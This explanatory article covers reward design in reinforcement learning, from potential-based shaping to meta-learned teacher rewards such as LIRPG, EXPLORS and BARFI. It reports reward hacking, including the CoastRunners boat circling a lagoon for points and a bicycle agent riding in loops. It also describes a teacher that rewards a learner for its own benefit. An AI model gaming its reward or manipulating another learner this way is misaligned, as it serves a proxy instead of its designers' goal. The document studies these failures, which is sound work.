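# Training a teacher model to generate rewards for a learner, compared with hand-designed rewards

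## What does a reward do, and why is it hard to write by hand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Usually a person writes the rule that turns behaviour into reward, but a second model, the teacher, can produce the reward for the agent, the learner. Some researchers train the teacher on how well its learner ends up doing, some have a language model write the reward as code, and others have a model grade the learner's behaviour directly. Whether these methods improve on a hand-written rule depends on what a reward does during learning and what mistakes people make when they write one.

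### From reward to behaviour

At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a goal or a time limit. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With discounting, a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

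Policy-gradient methods conduct this search by letting the learner act and then changing the policy's parameters θ a little:

Δθ = η Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and η sets the size of the step. The advantage Aₜ measures how much more reward followed that action than the learner expected from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative one become less likely. The reward enters the formula only through Aₜ, so a reward that is the same whatever the learner does has no effect on the policy.

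For language models a common version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, each answer i receives a score rᵢ, and every word-piece in that answer gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

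### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and the task itself

The main trouble with sparse rewards, which are given only for rare events, is that the learner gets no feedback most of the time. For example, a robot in a grid of rooms might have to fetch a key and open a locked door. A sparse reward is 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. A robot that starts by moving at random may need thousands of episodes before it happens to carry the key to the door and open it, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, for instance when the robot gets closer to the key, picks it up or approaches the door with it. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) tests reward designs on a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key before it reaches the goal.

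The designer wants the learner to open the door, and the task reward measures whether it does. The rewards for approaching the key matter only as a training signal. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system where a language model writes reward code, states this relation formally, building on a 2010 definition by Singh and colleagues. Given an environment, a learning algorithm and a fitness function F that scores finished policies, the problem is to find the reward function R that leads the algorithm to learn the policy with the highest score on F. This definition doesn't require R to resemble F, so a learner can learn the task well from a reward that describes it poorly, and may learn nothing from one that describes it exactly.

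### Shaping, and the form that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In the key-and-door task, the obvious addition is a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key. But if the robot can also drop the key, it can collect the bonus every two steps by repeatedly picking the key up and dropping it. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99²), or about 25. Opening the door is worth at most 1, plus a bonus or two on the way, so the best policy under the new reward never opens it.

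Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point, in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that cannot do this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how close the state is to success. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add to the task reward

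F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and its value depends on the starting state, not on what the learner does. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy and the ranking of the others stay the same.

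The potential in terminal states needs to be zero because otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would remain in the return. That term depends on how and when the episode ends, which the learner can influence.

In the key-and-door task, let Φ be 0.5 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.5, which discounts to −0.495, so the loop that was worth 25 is now worth nothing. The robot still gets an early signal that the key is useful, and it loses the bonus when the door opens.

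Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of how the environment behaves and what it rewards, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that repeat at every step, which can encourage the learner to prolong an episode, from one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. Even a one-time bonus can change which of two routes earns more reward.

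The proof does not require Φ to be a good guess, which helps if a model supplies it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes Φ from a model that handles images and text, and the best policy stays the same even where that model misjudges a state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does something similar with a model trained to score steps in robot manipulation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes methods that add a signal to the task reward from methods that replace it. The telescoping argument covers only methods that add a signal. If the teacher's score is the only reward, there is no original best policy for the proof to preserve.

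The proof also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on two small navigation tasks in which the agent sees only a patch of the grid and has to find the one gap in a line of wall or lava. As a control, they trained some agents with a plain progress bonus, which rewards getting closer to the goal without penalizing retreat. Agents didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus, and the trained agents moved in loops in nearly every episode. With the same distance information in potential form, agents learned the task in most runs.

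The choice of potential made a large difference too. On the lava task, with the wider of two fields of view, the sparse task reward alone gave a success rate of 0.56, averaged over training. Adding a potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, which is statistically indistinguishable from the sparse result, and adding one based on the shortest walkable path gave 0.84. But the shortest-path potential hurt learning on the wall task with the narrower view, where three of ten runs never learned the task, while all ten learned it with the sparse reward alone.

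With straight-line shaping, more episodes also ended in the lava early in training, 53% compared with 23% for the sparse reward. This happened because the potential was zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else in this experiment. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava ended the episode and brought an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brought about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total over the whole episode, as the theorem requires, but an agent's early updates respond to the immediate bonus. The experiment used small grids and one learning algorithm, so the numbers will not carry over to other settings, but the gap between what the theorem covers and what happens in training probably will.

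According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential would be the expected return from each state under the best policy. Anyone who had that would already have solved the task. So potential-based shaping makes a bonus safe, but the designer still has to know roughly how good each state is.

### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure, in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20%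 more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) later interpreted this as a shaping problem, in which the points for targets were an intermediate reward without the potential form, and they changed which policy was best. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason. Raising the reward received without doing better at what the designer wanted is called reward hacking.

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% reported that they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Asked whether they had observed suboptimal behaviour after training their agent, four of the 24 answered no, and seven reported an agent taking advantage of a loophole in the reward. The survey therefore supports the claim that most practitioners had seen a trained agent fall short, which may be the fault of the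 reward or of the learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards suboptimal, but that figure does not appear in the paper, and the question about suboptimal behaviour is the nearest item in the questionnaire.

The experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence than the survey. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience about an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants set only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least some layouts the best policy under their reward did worse than the intended one.

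One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1.0), being both is worst (−1.0), and relieving thirst matters more than relieving hunger, so "hungry but not thirsty" got 0.3 and "thirsty but not hungry" got −0.35. This is a defensible ranking of situations, but as a reward it gives the learner 0.3 per step for standing at the water and drinking, without risking the penalty for getting thirsty on the way to the food. The best policy is therefore to drink until time runs out. Most participants (83%) chose numbers this way, by judging how good each state is. But the learner maximises the sum of its rewards, and only 30% of participants mentioned anything about how rewards accumulate.

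Booth and colleagues also found a second problem, that a reward that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this grid under two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. In a further test, one reward function led to a task score of 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. Trial and error tends to select rewards that suit the algorithm being used. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted. These results come from a single toy domain, but they suggest that when someone compares a teacher's reward with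 a human's, part of the difference may come from which reward happens to suit the algorithm.

They advise defining two rewards, one that states the problem and another that is a freely tunable setting of the learning algorithm. Performance is always measured by the first.

### What hand-written rewards do well

Despite these problems, a hand-designed reward is still a reasonable default. It takes almost no compute, whereas using a large model to score every step of a long training run can take a lot. A person can also read it and find the faulty line when the learner misbehaves. Devidze lists interpretability as one of three properties a designed reward should have, along with leaving the best policy unchanged and being informative to the learner. A hand-designed reward also gives the same behaviour the same number throughout training, which makes it easier to compare runs and reproduce mistakes.

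Often the plain task reward is enough. In the food-and-water grid, every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants still shaped their rewards. Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' reward functions on four algorithms, and for two of them the best reward function was the task measure itself. In the wall task with the wider view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that shaping could add almost nothing because the sparse reward already worked. A teacher can help most when success is too rare to learn from or when nobody can write a test for it.

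Even when a teacher model turns a goal into a numerical reward, a person still has to supply the goal in a form the model can use.

| What the teacher supplies | What the learner receives | What a human still specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward function | A number at each step from a network trained on the learner's success | The task reward that defines success, and the environments to train in |
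| Written code | A reward program composed by a language model | In the system of Ma and colleagues, a task description, the environment's code and a fitness function |
| Scores for whole attempts | One number per finished answer or episode | The human judgements or written criteria behind the scores |
| Scores for steps | A number after each step, sometimes in potential form as in *Robo-Dopamine* | What counts as a step, and the examples or outcomes that define progress |

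## How can a teacher be trained on its learner's success?

Booth and colleagues advised designers to treat the training reward as a tunable setting of the learning algorithm and to measure performance by the task reward alone. To tune the training reward, a program can train a learner on it, measure how much task reward the learner earns, and adjust the training reward function to raise that amount. The training reward function is then the teacher, and the learner's task reward is the outer objective, which the teacher's training maximises.

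### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed an earlier version of the reward-design problem that Ma and colleagues use. Their fitness function F scores the learner's whole history h, including the mistakes it makes while learning, and not just the finished policy. For a learner A and a distribution of environments, the optimal reward function is the one in a given set with the highest expected fitness:

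r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)], where h is the history of learner A training on r

If F is the total task reward over the learner's lifetime, r* is the training reward that leads this learner to the highest total.

The optimal reward is defined for a particular learner, so a different learner may have a different optimal reward. Consistent with this, Booth and colleagues found that their ranking of reward functions changed when they changed the discount factor. If the set of candidate rewards includes the task reward, the optimal reward does at least as well as the task reward by definition. It is uncertain how much better it does and how much computation it takes to find.

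A learner with unlimited data, memory and computing power could find the best policy from the task reward, so no other reward would help it do better. Real learners stop early, or use networks too small to represent the best policy. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls them bounded agents. A reward that misdescribes the task can partly make up for a bounded agent's limits.

Singh and colleagues showed this in the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to human designers. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by making it possible to eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The learner had 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 settings of the same four numbers.

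The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, with positive rewards for not being hungry. It penalised thirst while hungry by 0.04, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also included such a penalty, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent from being thirsty far more often, but it ate too rarely. The penalty probably helps because drinking raises the agent's reward immediately, whereas the fitness function rewards drinking only after the agent has walked to the food and eaten.

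The most literal reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the learner rather than the task. The learner estimates the future reward for each action, and all its estimates start near zero. A small negative reward makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. The literal reward doesn't have this effect because it is never negative.

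In a second experiment, the agent could get food only by opening boxes, which held food only in the second half of its 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening boxes during the first 10,000 steps, when no behaviour could raise its fitness, and was ready when the food appeared.

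The researchers found these rewards by exhaustive search, running many simulated lifetimes for each candidate. This method works for a reward function with four numbers but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters.

### Two nested optimisations

With a network, it helps to know which way to change each parameter. Let η stand for the teacher's parameters, θ for the learner's, and J(θ) for the expected task return of the learner's policy. The problem has two levels:

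Outer: choose η to maximise J(θ*(η))

Inner: θ*(η) = the parameters that the learner reaches by training on the reward r_η

The outer level needs the derivative of a training run's result with respect to the reward used in it. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how to compute this derivative for a policy-gradient learner. Their method is called LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient). Earlier gradient-based methods had worked only for agents that plan with a model of their environment.

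LIRPG relies on the fact that the learner's update is a formula with the teacher's reward in it. The learner receives the task reward plus λ times the teacher reward, and after an episode it updates its policy:

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ (Gₜ + λGₜ^η) ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here α is the learner's step size, Gₜ is the discounted task reward from step t onwards, and Gₜ^η is the same sum for the teacher reward. A change in η affects the new policy θ′, which in turn affects the task return. The chain rule splits the effect into these two parts:

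∇η J(θ′) = ∇θ′ J(θ′) · ∇η θ′

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, taken at the updated policy. The second comes from differentiating the update formula. The old parameters θ and the task reward do not depend on η, so they drop out:

∇η θ′ = αλ Σₜ [Σᵢ≥ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇η r_η(sᵢ,aᵢ)] ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The product of the two factors is the meta-gradient. It shows whether a higher teacher reward would push the policy toward a higher or lower task return. Training raises the teacher's reward in the first case and lowers it in the second.

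One round of LIRPG goes as follows:

1. The learner runs an episode with its current policy θ and records the states, actions and task rewards.
2. The teacher gives each step a reward, and the learner updates its policy to θ′ on the weighted sum of the two rewards.
3. The algorithm estimates how the task return changes with θ′. Strictly, this needs a new episode from the updated policy. To save data, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the mismatch with the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the old one's.
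4. The algorithm multiplies the two factors and moves η a small step along the result.
5. The next round starts from θ′.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner chooses once between two actions, taking the first with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ = 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The task reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, but the learner trains only on the teacher's rewards, r₁ and r₂, which both start at 0. The learner's step size is 1 and the teacher's is 4.

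The learner's expected teacher reward is σ(θ)r₁ + (1 − σ(θ))r₂. Its derivative with respect to θ is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))(r₁ − r₂), which at θ = 0 makes the learner's update

θ′ = 0 + 1 × 0.25 × (r₁ − r₂)

Both rewards are zero, so θ′ is still 0. But by the formula, θ′ would rise by 0.25 for each unit of r₁ and fall by 0.25 for each unit of r₂. The expected task reward is σ(θ′), and its derivative at 0 is also 0.25. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for r₁ and −0.0625 for r₂. With a step size of 4, the teacher's rewards become +0.25 and −0.25.

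In the learner's next update, the difference between the rewards is 0.5, so θ moves to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probability of the first action rises to σ(0.125), or 0.531.

Training directly on the task reward would have been faster at this point, since a single update would have raised the probability to 0.562. But the teacher keeps adjusting its two rewards, and by the learner's fourth update they differ by 1.48, while the task rewards always differ by 1. After six updates, including the first, which changed nothing, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.826, compared with 0.792 for a learner trained on the task reward throughout. The teacher compensates for the learner's fixed step size by exaggerating the difference between the actions. A person could also have compensated by choosing a larger step.

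The example uses exact averages, but a real learner has to estimate them from the actions it takes. If it never tries the first action, it receives no task reward, so the estimated meta-gradient is zero and the teacher doesn't change.

### From one update to a whole lifetime

LIRPG optimizes its reward for the task return after only one learner update. A reward that encourages exploration may take hundreds of updates to improve the task return, and may lower it until then. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues therefore changed the outer objective to the lifetime return, which is the discounted task reward that a learner collects from its random starting policy to the end of its training.

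The 2020 teacher also differs from the one in LIRPG, which accompanies a single learner on a single task and adds to the task reward. The 2020 teacher trains many learners in succession, and its reward replaces the task reward in their updates. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, and its input is the learner's entire lifetime so far. It can therefore reward the learner for visiting a new place and stop once the learner has been there.

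Its training goes through these steps:

1. Draw a task at random and create a learner with a random policy.
2. Let the learner act and update its policy N times on the teacher's rewards. In the experiments N was 5.
3. Compute the meta-gradient of the lifetime return through those N updates, and update the teacher.
4. Update a second network, the lifetime value function, which predicts how much task reward the learner will collect in the rest of its life.
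5. Continue with the same learner from step 2 until its lifetime ends, then return to step 1.

The exact meta-gradient would run through every update in the lifetime, which can mean thousands, and the computer would have to keep all of them in memory. Stopping after N updates avoids this but cuts off the later consequences. The lifetime value function V stands in for some of them. If the learner has collected n further rewards before the cut, the algorithm estimates its lifetime return from step t as

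Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(τₜ₊ₙ)

where τₜ₊ₙ is the history up to the cut. Suppose the learner tries an unfamiliar object and gets a negative task reward. The episode looks like a failure, but the history now contains the information that this object is bad, and V can assign a value to that. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the return of a single episode, performance fell on three of their four tasks, all of which required exploration across episodes.

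The stand-in is incomplete because the derivative still leaves out how a reward given now changes the policy more than N updates later. V can therefore only be used to credit the reward for the situation the learner has reached by then.

The method also needs a lot of training. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the teacher 200,000 times. With five learner updates per teacher update in each lifetime, producing one reward function for a small grid world took about 64 million learner updates. This much training is easier to justify if the reward can be reused, and in these experiments the reward worked for new learners, including some with different actions or a different learning algorithm.

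### What LIRPG gained over its baseline

The 2018 experiments tested only whether a teacher that is still learning can help a learner on a single task. Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to a standard learner on 15 Atari games and trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. The learner with a teacher did better than the same learner without one on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, with scores scaled to human performance. On 13 games, it also did better than a learner given a simple hand-designed addition to its reward, a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive.

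The comparison is biased towards the teacher, though. For each game, the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another setting, and reported the best result. The baseline kept its default settings, and they chose the size of the survival bonus on two games and used it for all 15. Picking the best of up to 24 settings would tend to produce an improvement even if the teacher's rewards did nothing, so the nine larger gains are better evidence than the fact that there was an improvement on every game.

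The experiments with simulated walking and running robots are more convincing, because the teacher's settings were the same for all five robots. The researchers made the task reward sparse by withholding it and delivering the accumulated total every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the teacher improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. The researchers then updated the learner using only the teacher's reward. Compared with using both rewards, performance was similar on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The teacher had therefore learned enough about the task to replace the reward it was trained on, at least for these robots.

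### Alternatives to the meta-gradient

Unlike the meta-gradient, an evolutionary outer loop does not need to differentiate the learner's update rule. It keeps a population of reward functions, trains learners on each, and makes altered copies of those whose learners did best. But a learner's whole lifetime of training yields only one score, and that score does not show which of the reward function's parameters helped.

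*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) gets more information out of each lifetime by treating the teacher as a reinforcement-learning agent. The teacher's actions are the rewards it gives the learner, and its own reward is the learner's task reward. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm then makes the teacher's more successful choices more likely. Because the learner's updates are treated as part of an unpredictable environment, the method needs no second derivatives and works with any learner. The training signal is probably noisier, though, since the algorithm has to discover by trial and error what the chain rule would have provided. The paper does not compare the two approaches directly.

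One experiment compared the teacher's rewards with the benchmark's own dense rewards, which people had designed. A simulated robot arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button, and each learner had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. On all three tasks, learners succeeded more often with the teacher's rewards, even though the teacher's only information about the task reward during these tests was a sparse success signal. But the teacher had trained beforehand on 50 variations of the same task, with the dense hand-designed reward as its outer objective. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher can turn a human's dense reward into a better training signal for very short training runs, but not that it can do without the human's reward. Success rates were considerably lower on kinds of task that the teacher had not trained on.

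#### EXPLORS

None of these teachers can learn anything until a learner earns some task reward. Devidze's method, EXPLORS, addresses this by giving the learner the sum of three rewards: the task reward, a learned teacher reward, and an exploration bonus. The bonus for a state is proportional to 1/√N, where N is roughly the number of times the learner has visited it, so the bonus is larger for less-visited states.

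EXPLORS also has a simpler teacher update. Devidze derives the meta-gradient for an idealised learner instead of differentiating the actual learner's update. The idealised learner stores a separate number for each action in each state and looks one step ahead. The resulting update raises the teacher's reward for an action, relative to the other actions in that state, in proportion to the action's advantage under the task reward. It needs only samples of the learner's behaviour, so it works for learners that don't use policy gradients.

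A theorem shows how much the bonus can matter. The learner starts in a chain of states, with the only reward n₁ steps to the right and a dead end n₂ steps to the left. For a simplified learner, the expected number of steps needed to learn the best policy is at least 2^(n₁−1) with the task reward alone, and the same bound holds after adding a learned reward. The learner needs n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps with only the bonus, and at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 with both the bonus and the learned reward. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, it needs at least 524,288 steps without the bonus, 1,240 with the bonus alone, and at most 62 with both. The learned reward helps because it lets the learner stop exploring once it has found the goal.

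In experiments on a chain, a set of rooms and a key-and-goal task, EXPLORS outperformed each of its parts used alone. When the key-and-goal task also gave a reward of 0.01 for reaching the goal without the right key, three methods that learn a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than having no teacher. One of the three was an adaptation of LIRPG. These environments are all small, and counting visits gets harder when a learner rarely reaches the same state twice.

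#### BARFI

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, deal with the truncation problem by assuming that the learner trains until it converges. Their method, BARFI, does not need to trace the path the learner took to get there. Let Δ(θ, η) be the learner's average update. At convergence the parameters have stopped moving, so Δ(θ*, η) = 0. If η changes slightly, θ* has to shift so that this stays true. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

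dθ*/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂η

Multiplying this by the policy gradient of the task return gives the meta-gradient for the whole training run. The inverse would be too large to compute for a neural network, so BARFI approximates it with a series of products that take less computation. Its time and memory use grow linearly with the number of parameters.

BARFI's formula assumes that the learner converges, but in the two-action example, any fixed difference between the rewards makes θ grow forever. Adding a term of −0.25θ to the learner's update keeps θ small and lets it converge. With both rewards at zero, ∂Δ/∂θ is −0.25 and ∂Δ/∂r₁ is 0.25, so dθ*/dr₁ = 1. The derivative through a single update is 0.25, and through five updates it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. Truncation therefore underestimates the reward's full effect, and the error is large if only one update is included. In practice, people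 often stop training before the learner converges, and the formula then describes a policy that the learner never reaches.

BARFI's teacher also starts from a person's suggestions. It learns how much weight to give the task reward and a hand-designed extra reward in each state, and can add a term of its own. The outer objective penalises long-sighted discounting, which favours rewards that give useful feedback straight away. Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on balancing a pole, where the maximum score is 500. When the extra reward was for copying a bad policy, BARFI scored 476, while simply adding the two rewards scored 9. When the extra reward favoured a good policy, BARFI scored slightly lower than simple addition, 487 against 499.

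#### Learning only a potential

A teacher can also learn the potential Φ for potential-based shaping, which limits it to rewards that cannot change the best policy. In *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues train a network on many related tasks to estimate the best achievable return from each state, and use that estimate as the potential. If the estimate were exact, the best action in every state would have an expected shaped reward of zero, the highest of any action, so the learner could choose well by considering only the next reward.

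This teacher's outer objective is the accuracy of its value estimates, a proxy for the learner's success. For each training task, the algorithm adjusts the network once with data from that task and measures how accurate the estimates are afterwards. It then changes the network's starting parameters so that the same adjustment produces more accurate estimates. The assumption is that accurate values make good shaping rewards.

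On 40 mazes the network had not trained on, learners given the learned potential improved faster than learners given a hand-designed potential based on straight-line or city-block distance to the goal. Those distances ignore walls, as did the straight-line potential that failed to help in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task. Zou and colleagues put the extra computing time for this kind of training at about 20%.

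The restriction that makes a potential safe also makes it weaker. In the two-action example, both actions start from the same state and end the episode, so a potential adds the same amount to both rewards and does not affect the choice. More generally, Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient learner unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Their proof does not cover the learners in the maze experiment, which estimated action values instead.

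| Outer loop | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient, as in LIRPG | An update rule that can be differentiated, and some task reward to learn from | Second derivatives, and memory that grows with each update covered |
| Evolution or exhaustive search | Only a final score for each learner | Whole lifetimes of training for every candidate |
| Black-box reinforcement learning | Only a record of the learner's experience | Many lifetimes, with a noisier signal |
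| EXPLORS | A way to count visits to similar states | Little beyond ordinary training |
| BARFI | A learner that converges | Training to convergence, and an approximate matrix inverse |
| Learned potential | Related tasks with the same kind of states | About 20% more computing time, and less influence over the learner |

### When the teacher maximises its own return

The chain rule works for any outer objective, including one that benefits the teacher and not the learner. If the outer objective were the score in CoastRunners, a successful teacher would produce boats that are even better at circling the lagoon.

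*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang et al., 2020) studies several agents that share an environment. Each agent has its own task reward and can also give rewards to the others. An agent learns which behavior to reward by differentiating through the recipients' policy updates, as in LIRPG, but the outer objective is the return of the agent giving the rewards.

In the two-action example, suppose the teacher receives a reward of 1 when the learner takes the second action and nothing otherwise. The first factor of the meta-gradient changes sign, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The teacher's rewards become −0.25 and +0.25, and the learner's probability of taking the first action, which is good for the learner, falls from 0.5 to 0.469. The recipients in the 2020 paper are better protected because they still receive their own task reward. If the learner in the example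 did too, the teacher would have to give a reward of more than 1 for the second action before the learner came to prefer it.

Both agents can also benefit when one rewards the other. In one of the paper's games, two agents are in a room whose door opens only while one of them holds a lever. Holding the lever lowers that agent's reward by 1, while the other agent earns 10 by leaving. Neither has a reason to pull the lever for the other's benefit, so agents that learn separately tend to stay put. If one agent gives its partner a reward slightly above 1 for pulling the lever, it can leave and collect the 10, and both gain. Yang and colleagues found that agents able to reward each other often divided the work nearly optimally. This happened because, in these games, the agent giving the reward needed the other's help and had to make it worthwhile. A teacher that controls the learner's entire reward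 does not have to offer anything in return.

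## What do rewards learned this way capture, and do they transfer?

A neural network reward function is hard to interpret directly, but researchers can train new learners on it and observe how those learners behave. Zheng and colleagues did this with their 2020 teacher, the recurrent network trained to maximize lifetime return. They built four small grid-world tasks, each requiring a different kind of knowledge.

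For each task, the teacher trained over thousands of lifetimes and then gave its rewards to new learners with random starting policies. Other learners trained on hand-designed rewards: the task reward alone, or the task reward plus either a count-based bonus for rarely visited states or a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the learner's own model of the environment predicts badly. The hand-designed rewards carry nothing over from earlier lifetimes, whereas the teacher was trained on many versions of the same task. The comparison therefore shows how much useful experience a reward can hold, but not that a learned reward beats one written by a person with the same experience.

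### Four tasks and what the reward encouraged

Empty Rooms has four connected rooms and one invisible goal cell. The goal stays in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves to a random cell for the next lifetime. New learners improved faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or the count-based bonus. Until the learner found the goal, the teacher rewarded it for going to places it hadn't visited. Afterwards the teacher steered it back to the goal and stopped encouraging exploration, presumably because no lifetime had contained a second goal. The count-based and curiosity bonuses kept drawing learners elsewhere after they had found the goal.

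In Random ABC, a 5-by-5 room holds three objects, and reaching one of them ends the episode. Each object's reward is random but stays fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. It falls between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. Always going to C would earn an average of 0.25 per episode, compared with zero for A. But a learner that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one averages about 0.40 per episode from the third episode on.

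Learners with the teacher's reward came close to a hand-written strategy that does this. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1. The teacher's rewards encouraged the learner to go to A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third, and discouraged it from going to B throughout. The teacher compares A with C because the learner's only memory of earlier episodes is its policy.

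Key-Box puts the three rewards inside boxes and adds a key, which the learner must pick up before it can open any of them. The key gives no reward, and everything in the room changes place every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Learners trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. The teacher learned from the task reward that the key matters, though a person could have written a bonus for picking it up, as in the key-and-door task.

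In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, and the two swap every 250 episodes. Learners with the teacher's reward recovered from each swap faster than the others. A few episodes before a swap, the teacher began to give negative rewards for going to the object that was still best, and the learner's choices became more random. This lowers task reward somewhat at first, but a learner that nearly always goes to A almost never tries C, so it would take a long time to notice that C had become the better choice.

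### Why the teacher needs the learner's history

Zheng and colleagues also trained a teacher that could see only the current step, and its learners did much worse. Without a memory, a teacher can't adjust its rewards to what the learner has already done. In Empty Rooms, the teacher should reward the learner for reaching an unvisited corner only until the learner has found the goal. In Random ABC, the right reward for going to C depends on whether the learner has already tried A and what it got there.

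A count-based bonus also depends on the learner's history, but only on where the learner has been. It doesn't record whether the learner has found what it was looking for, so it keeps rewarding exploration for too long.

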